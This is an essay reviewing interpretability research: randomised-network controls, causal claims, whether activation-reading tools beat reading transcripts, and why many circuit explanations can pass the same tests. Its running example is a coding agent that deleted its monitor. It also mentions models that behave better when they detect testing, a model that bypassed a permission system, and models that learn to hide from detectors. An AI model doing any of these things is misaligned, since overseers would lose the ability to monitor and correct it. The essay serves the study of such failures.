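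*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. If the summary is accurate, this is evidence against a strong tendency to deceive that only the awareness of being tested holds back. The strength of that evidence depends on whether suppression would have revealed such a tendency. The models Hua trained to act differently in evaluations could serve as positive controls. If suppression doesn't bring out the planted behaviour in those models, the Mythos Preview result is only weak evidence against hidden deception.

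### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods that were standard then. Some regions of its brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so chance alone produced some false positives.

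Méloux and colleagues argue that research on the inside of AI systems has the same kind of problem. Their dead salmon is a neural network with random weights, which has the structure of a real model but has learned nothing. They collect studies in which popular methods nevertheless produced plausible explanations of such networks:

| Method | Result on randomised networks |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most | The maps still looked plausible after researchers randomised the weights |
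| Probes | They recovered information with surprisingly high accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoders | They found features that seemed interpretable |
| Circuit discovery | It found several incompatible explanations in very small networks |
| Causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler causal model | Existing methods can, in general, find a match |

A probe can succeed on a random network because different words still produce different activations. The probe can learn which activations go with which label, and so learn a concept that the network itself never learned.

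Méloux and colleagues propose a simple test. Investigators apply the same method to the real network and to B randomised copies, and count how many copies score at least as well as the real one. If that number is c, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (B + 1)

They tried this on three sets of probes, using 20 randomised copies each time. The first set predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, using activations from BERT, an older language model. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only BERT's middle layers passed. The third set predicted the locations of places from the activations of Pythia, a small model, and its final layers passed. The test can therefore reject some findings and keep others. It was fairly coarse, though, because with 20 copies the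 smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which would not survive a correction for testing a dozen layers.

Beating a random network is a very weak test, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody investigating the coding agent thinks its weights are random. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to compare their findings with explicit alternatives that might be true. For example, if a probe for "intends to escape oversight" scores high when the agent deletes its monitor, investigators should also apply it when the agent deletes a harmless program that was slowing things down. If the score is just as high, the probe doesn't help distinguish subversion from an attempt to be useful, even if it would easily beat 20 random networks.

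### Matching the claim to the evidence

Many of these mistakes come from measuring one thing and claiming another. Joshi and colleagues want every claim about a model's internals to name its estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. Researchers should also state which interventions would measure it, and which explanations the evidence can't tell apart. To sort the questions, they use a three-step ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, here with refusal as the example:

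| Kind of question | Example | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Observation, for instance with a probe |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often it refuses? | Ablation, patching or steering |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Would changing these activations have made it refuse? | A causal model that specifies what stays fixed in that case |

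Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish another. A probe can predict refusals from information the model doesn't use, and an ablation that reduces refusals across a hundred prompts doesn't show what would have happened on one particular prompt.

Incident investigators need to explain a single case, such as why an agent deleted the monitor, and an average effect may not explain it. If removing a component lowers the rate of deletion from 40% to 10% over many reruns, the component matters on average, but the agent might have deleted the monitor in the original run even without that component. Investigators can sometimes learn more about the original run by rerunning the model from the exact point before the decision, as they did with the July incidents at Anthropic. They still have to decide what to hold fixed, including whether to fix the random word choices that followed.

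Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often claims go beyond the evidence. In 53.5% of those they could score (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%), the wording could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supported. For instance, a paper might report that changing a component affected a behaviour, and then call it "the circuit" for that behaviour. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases like this aren't counted. Language models assigned the ratings and agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measured wording, so it doesn't show that half of the findings are false.

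Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, favour a more pragmatic standard. They would judge a method by whether it helps with a well-chosen practical task, and worry less about whether it has found the true internal variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed there but fail elsewhere. They compare this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. The pragmatic standard may be enough for a filter that somebody can keep checking, but it is less adequate for predicting what an agent will do in an untested situation.

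### Do these tools improve on reading the transcript?

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) ran a practical test of the tools that read activations, using data from CHIVE, its automated pipeline of prompt-editing experiments.

In one case, Google's openly available model Gemma 3 had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, the first value and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled the model.

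The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into questions about whether a given edit would change the rate of a given behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. A language model read the transcript and estimated the probability of a change of at least 30 points. Some of these predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

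These were the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect:

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
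| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers tried different numbers of tool calls, asked about more of the text, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but none of this helped. The results were the same with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with a model that reasons before it answers.

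The predictors did use the interpretability tools, which sometimes misled them. In one transcript, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma's activations represented famous streamers, of whom xQc is one. After reading them, the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

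More often, the tools described both the suspected cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Of the 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, only three came with a description that explicitly stated the causal link. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. By Bayes' theorem, such a clue multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.6 (47 divided by 30), which would raise an even chance to only 61%. The transcript already contained nearly all of the same information, so the tools added little beyond it.

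Similar tools had done better in some earlier tests, including tests on models with planted behaviours. The researchers suggest that a planted behaviour often leaves traces of something that isn't in the prompt, such as a secret word, and a tool can pick that out. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary feature of the prompt, where anyone can already see it, but it's hard to tell which feature matters.

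The result is a good reason to doubt claims that reading activations reveals the causes of everyday behaviour. But the test has no positive control, because nobody knows how high a score is possible without running the edits. Even models that the researchers trained directly on the results of such edits only roughly matched Opus 4.8 reading the transcript, so there may have been little left for any tool to add. The test also didn't cover ablation, patching or steering. The researchers excluded methods that alter the model because using them would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict.

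Defenders of interpretability tools sometimes say the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. To see whether models could suggest the same hypotheses without the tools, the researchers used four published cases in which a tool had pointed to a cause, including the one in which Claude replied in Russian to an English message. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. The researchers expect that a leading model would usually find a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the catch-all becomes less of a problem, but investigators may have dozens of rival explanations to exclude.

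### What this means for system cards

Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Several of the researchers behind CHIVE work there, and they give reasons why *Would this change your answer?* doesn't settle how useful the tools are for that purpose:

- System cards mostly use the tools where nobody can check the answer by editing the prompt.
- The behaviours in the experiment were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. A more sophisticated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the network.
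- System cards often make claims about what a model believed, and such a claim can be valuable even if it doesn't predict the effect of an edit.
- Investigators can concentrate on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in the experiment.

These points are reasonable, but they mainly show that the tools might work better elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that failure on simple, checkable cases isn't encouraging for harder ones. They also point out that claims about beliefs often imply something about causes. According to one system card, a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system when it thought doing so was illegitimate, and researchers can't establish that by reading the activations.

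The researchers conclude that causal claims based on such readings should count only as suggestive until experiments support them. They would also like system cards to separate what the tools revealed from what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript. Most published case studies don't make this comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much the tools contributed.

### Does evidence of misalignment have to end in behaviour?

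Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives a different reason not to rely on internals, which is that the evidence may not persuade people. Suppose a tool reads a model's activations and reports that some action would have terrible consequences and is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't understand how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that this would convince a company to withdraw the model or spend heavily on safety, even if the tool had a very good record. A strong response will probably require behaviour that many people can recognise as bad.

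This is a prediction about people, so it could be right even if the evidence from internals were excellent. It could also stop being true. One reader replied that interpretability researchers should take it as a challenge to explain their results better. People might come to trust a tool whose warnings had repeatedly proved correct, as they trust medical scans they can't read themselves. But a tool can build that record only if people can check its warnings, usually against behaviour.

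Redwood Research does see several uses for internal evidence. Investigators could use it to find inputs on which a model does something plainly wrong, although they would have to show that their search wasn't so extensive that it would have found such inputs for any model. Staff who found the evidence convincing could adjust their own precautions. A company could commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act on a certain detector result. Researchers could use a good detector to test ways of removing misalignment. Another reader objected that training against a detector may only teach the model to hide from it, which is a serious risk unless the detector is very robust.

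The use of internal measurements closest to the coding agent's case is to help interpret behaviour that everyone has already seen. Redwood Research thinks internal evidence could give one interpretation minor or moderate support but is unlikely to provide most of the evidence.

The best argument for giving internal measurements more weight is that some candidate causes predict the same behaviour in every test investigators can run. A safe model and one that behaves safely only when it recognises a test may be indistinguishable from outside, at least until somebody deploys them. Steering can sometimes separate them by suppressing the model's recognition of the test, and people can then read a record of what the model did. This record meets Redwood Research's condition better than a probe's score does. A sceptic could still say that the investigators created the bad behaviour by tampering with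 the network, so the investigators would need to find an ordinary input that makes the unaltered model behave the same way.

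## Do the tests leave only one explanation of the mechanism?

Researchers who find a circuit that passes their tests often call it "the" mechanism behind a behaviour. This is justified only if no other circuit would have passed, and researchers who have looked for others have usually found many.

An explanation is identifiable when the evidence and the stated criteria leave exactly one explanation. The idea comes from statistics. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't identify them, however precisely they measure the sum. If the list of explanations is incomplete, elimination can leave a single explanation that is false. When explanations aren't identifiable, the true one may well be on the list, but others pass every test too.

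### A network small enough to search completely

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that a computer could go through the possible explanations one by one. Their main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output.

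A network could compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true. Both algorithms always give the same answers, so you could only tell which one the network uses by looking inside it.

Researchers usually search for a mechanism in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. In the first, they tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and kept the circuits that still got every answer right. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", in a way that matched its activations. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could be carrying out its intermediate steps. To test each match, they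 changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and kept the match only if the two outputs always agreed.

| Kind of explanation | Number that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Ways of locating two chosen algorithms in the network | 159, with some for each algorithm |

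The list of circuits was exhaustive, so the catch-all had a probability of zero, but 85 circuits still survived elimination. The other two lists were incomplete because the researchers ignored gates spread over several neurons and tried only two of the 56 algorithms they could have tested. Longer lists could only have added survivors.

The figure of 85 circuits may exaggerate the disagreement. The whole network is also a circuit by the researchers' definition, so some of the 85 may differ only in how many unnecessary connections they include. Extra connections don't explain why a single circuit had hundreds of interpretations, or why two different algorithms both fitted the network perfectly.

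One reason so many circuits passed is that the test only checks whether a part of the network can do the job alone, not whether the whole network relies on that part. When several circuits pass, the test can't show which one the network uses.

Larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. They had to skip the densest circuits, so the larger figures are underestimates. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one way of locating an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

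Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks. But a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can extract several and compare them. Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy the next word from an earlier sequence. After "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, the model should continue with "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data.

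They used a program that tests the network's connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. They obtained 75 circuits from four groups of words and a mixture of the four, with three repetitions of each. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from the same group of words shared only about 39% of their combined connections, and two from different groups shared 37%. The program was evidently choosing among many possible circuits even when the words were equally common.

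These structural differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Some connections appeared only in circuits for one group of words, such as rare words. When the researchers added these to the connections that all the circuits shared, the gain in accuracy on the other groups was 81% to 97% of the gain on the group they came from. In the four larger models, the researchers also copied the network's internal state from a run with one group of words into a run with another. The output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both runs used the same group.

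A test may find no difference because it can't detect one, so Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The original tests found clear differences in these models, where connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore probably detect separate mechanisms, although those in a pretrained model might be subtler.

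Whole circuits are still not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits extracted with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while those extracted with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues think this is because the circuits for rarer words are larger. When they repeated the experiment on a grammar task, the main result held, but the asymmetry mostly reversed.

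### Circuits that succeed on different examples

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Mahale extracted circuits under 15,840 combinations of settings, such as how connections were removed and how success was measured, all taken from published software. About half of the combinations produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

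Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples on average, but circuits with unrelated errors would have agreed almost as often. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The measure of agreement was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, and offers this as a reply to Makou and colleagues.

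The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method. The circuits also differed in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the words used to extract it. A third of Mahale's circuits had just ten of the model's 32,491 connections. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and guessing between the two names would give 50%. There is no reason to expect circuits with accuracy near 50% to succeed on the same examples, whatever mechanism the full model uses.

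The researchers also measured different things. Among Mahale's circuits, agreement rose to 92% at the most favourable size, which is within the 78% to 93% that Makou and colleagues report for their larger models. Kappa was still close to zero at that size, so the few remaining errors did not tend to coincide. But removing most of a network does a lot of damage, which could easily make two circuits containing the same mechanism produce different errors. Mahale did not test whether the connections in one circuit also help where another was extracted, and the main evidence on the other side comes from that kind of test.

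In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the same model and task as Mahale and deliberately searched for circuits that were as different as possible. They found two that shared only 4.1% of their combined connections, yet both got every example right. Low overlap therefore doesn't by itself make circuits behave differently. Mahale's result is good evidence that reasonable-looking settings can yield circuits that behave differently, but weak evidence that accurate circuits for this task use different mechanisms.

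### When two ablations disagree

"Removing" a component can mean several things, which is part of the trouble. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example using small groups of neurons rather than whole circuits. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This looks like strong evidence that the selected neurons help the model recall capitals.

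Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the answer hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model needed their signal, but there was no evidence that the signal contained anything about Paris or any other particular capital. The results of the two ablations differed because zeroing tests whether the model needs the signal at all, while swapping in values from other questions tests whether it needs anything specific to this question. An investigator who used only zeroing could easily conclude that neurons store facts when they only provide a general signal the model needs.

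Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, including the empty one. In a further experiment, three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 chosen neurons from a run where the model had to name the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of the 32 cases, while copying the values of random neurons never did.

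The full group was rarely necessary. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, perhaps because almost any intervention could then change it. Yavuz noticed this pattern only after seeing the data. The experiments are small and cover only subsets of neurons that Yavuz had already selected. But they show that it can be misleading to say that "these 12 neurons" produced an answer, even after a successful intervention with a random control.

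### Describing what the survivors share

Investigators may not need to choose between the circuits that survive the tests. If all of these circuits imply the same claim, investigators can accept it without knowing which circuit is right. For example, if the coding agent represents the code as a monitor in every circuit that could explain the deletion, investigators can rule out simple confusion as the cause.

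The copying experiments suggest that this can work. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared under at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The part common to all five conditions included many attention heads of two familiar types. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. One type attends to the word just before each word, and the other uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Researchers can therefore say roughly how these models copy, but can't give a definitive list of the connections involved.

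Chen and colleagues also found more in common between their circuits than the 4.1% suggests. Twenty circuits for the sentence task shared only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of them. The researchers stress how small this overlap is, yet those 11 connections alone achieved more than 90% accuracy. Counting shared connections can therefore make circuits look almost unrelated even when the few they share account for most of their performance.

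A coarser description doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Mahale translated each circuit into a plain statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour involves many components, mainly in the early layers. The next, from 28%, was that it involves a few, mainly in the late layers. When Mahale reduced the statements to early, middle or late layers and compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still differed. Some of these circuits were very inaccurate, so the figure may be lower for good ones. But "late layers" is about as coarse as a claim about location can be. The copying circuits matched in what their components do, so comparing function may be more promising than comparing location.

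Coarse tests can also make a poor explanation look good. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every connection that leaves its components, including connections that are not in the circuit. When Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five conditions in this way, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. They recommend keeping only the connections in the circuit.

A description of the mechanism can also be so coarse that it explains nothing. All 85 circuits in the small network compute XOR, but we knew the network did that before looking inside. A description that fits all the circuits is useful to an investigator only if it still rules out one of the candidate causes. In a large model, investigators see only a sample of the surviving circuits, so a claim that holds for every circuit in the sample could fail for the next one they find.

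### Adding criteria such as simplicity

Another response is to make the criteria stricter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains its own explanation, which consists of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They hold that this explanation is unique. An investigator's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the output isn't enough.

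This is a better standard than accuracy alone, but even if there is only one truth about the network, investigators may not be able to identify it. The interpretations of the XOR circuits already had to match the activations, and the located algorithms had to match the effects of interventions, yet many passed. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. That would probably exclude many of the explanations that passed. But investigators who take this requirement far enough may end up with an accurate description of the whole network that hardly explains it.

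They could instead rank the remaining explanations by explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss these virtues in a companion paper. Philosophers usually count simplicity and unification (explaining many things at once) among them.

Which explanation is simplest can depend on which operations we treat as basic. Using only "and", "or" and "not", computing XOR as "at least one but not both" takes four operations, while computing it as "first but not second, or second but not first" takes five. If "but not" counts as a single operation, both take three. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

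The simplest circuit can also be a poor guide to the full model. Chen and colleagues reduced their 11 shared connections to three, which got 86.7% of the sentences right on their own. But removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. An investigator who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered, and would have made the same mistake with the two sentences in the coding agent's prompt that were each sufficient.

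Whether the three connections were indispensable as a group depended on how the researchers defined the task. When they excluded all three from their search, they found no accurate circuit for the whole task. But when they divided the sentences into two types by the order of the names, they found an accurate circuit for each type that used none of the three.

Choosing the simplest remaining explanation brings back some of the difficulties of abduction, because the investigator accepts it over rivals that the evidence hasn't excluded. The bad lot objection doesn't apply to the circuits in the XOR network, because the list had to include the true one. But the investigator still needs a reason to think that a network is more likely to use simpler circuits. Woodward's objection also applies: the fact that an explanation would be neat if true is no evidence that it is true. In a language model,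 the bad lot objection applies as well, because investigators can't list every circuit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account offers part of a reason to prefer simple explanations. A network that performs well on new examples must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and a short description can capture a regularity. This makes it plausible that some compact account of the network exists. But that isn't a reason to favour the circuit with the fewest connections, particularly since networks often have several ways of doing the same thing. Researchers could test the preference for simplicity on the networks they already build by hand, whose mechanisms are known. However, Chen and colleagues point out that these tests rely on there being a single correct mechanism.

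Unification has a similar weakness. Yavuz found that the 12 neurons in the capitals experiment had much the same effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. By that standard they gave a unified explanation, but they worked so widely because they carried nothing specific to any question. A test of breadth is more informative when it could have failed for a relevant reason. The copying circuits, for example, worked across groups of words, and the same tests had shown that circuits for different rules do not.

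### Treating the circuit as a tool

Investigators can also adopt something like Nanda's pragmatic standard, which asks only that a circuit be useful for predicting or controlling the model. This is a form of instrumentalism, a view for which Méloux and colleagues cite van Fraassen. The standard has already helped to settle the dispute over Makelov and colleagues' finding about patching. Defenders of the criticised method replied, among other things, that its explanations still predict and control behaviour. Both sides could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

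Someone who only wants to predict the output can use any of the 85 XOR circuits, because they all give the right answer for every possible input. But Joshi and colleagues warned that explanations of a language model may succeed on the tested inputs and fail on others. Mahale's circuits disagreed even on the tested examples, so the choice of tool mattered there.

Controlling a behaviour is more demanding than predicting it, because the model may have another way to produce it. A developer who disables a circuit for some harmful behaviour needs to check that the behaviour has stopped, including on inputs beyond those used to find the circuit, but doesn't need to know whether the circuit is "the" mechanism.

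An instrumentalist, who treats a circuit only as a useful tool, also has to give up some conclusions, such as that an agent deleted its monitor because the agent represented the code as a threat. The circuit can still support the claim that changing certain activations would have prevented the deletion, if someone has tested that. This may be all a developer needs to fix the problem, but it doesn't show which of the candidate causes is correct.

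Mahale focuses on a different use, the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An auditor needs to know whether another competent analyst would have filed a compatible account. Mahale proposes that analysts declare every defensible combination of settings, run them all, and report what share of the resulting circuits supports the most common statement. For the sentence task that share was 41%, but the most lenient standard Mahale considered would require 80%. The share depends on which settings count as defensible. Including circuits that barely perform the task probably lowers it, so an analyst who excluded them in advance could expect a higher share, but would still have to report it.
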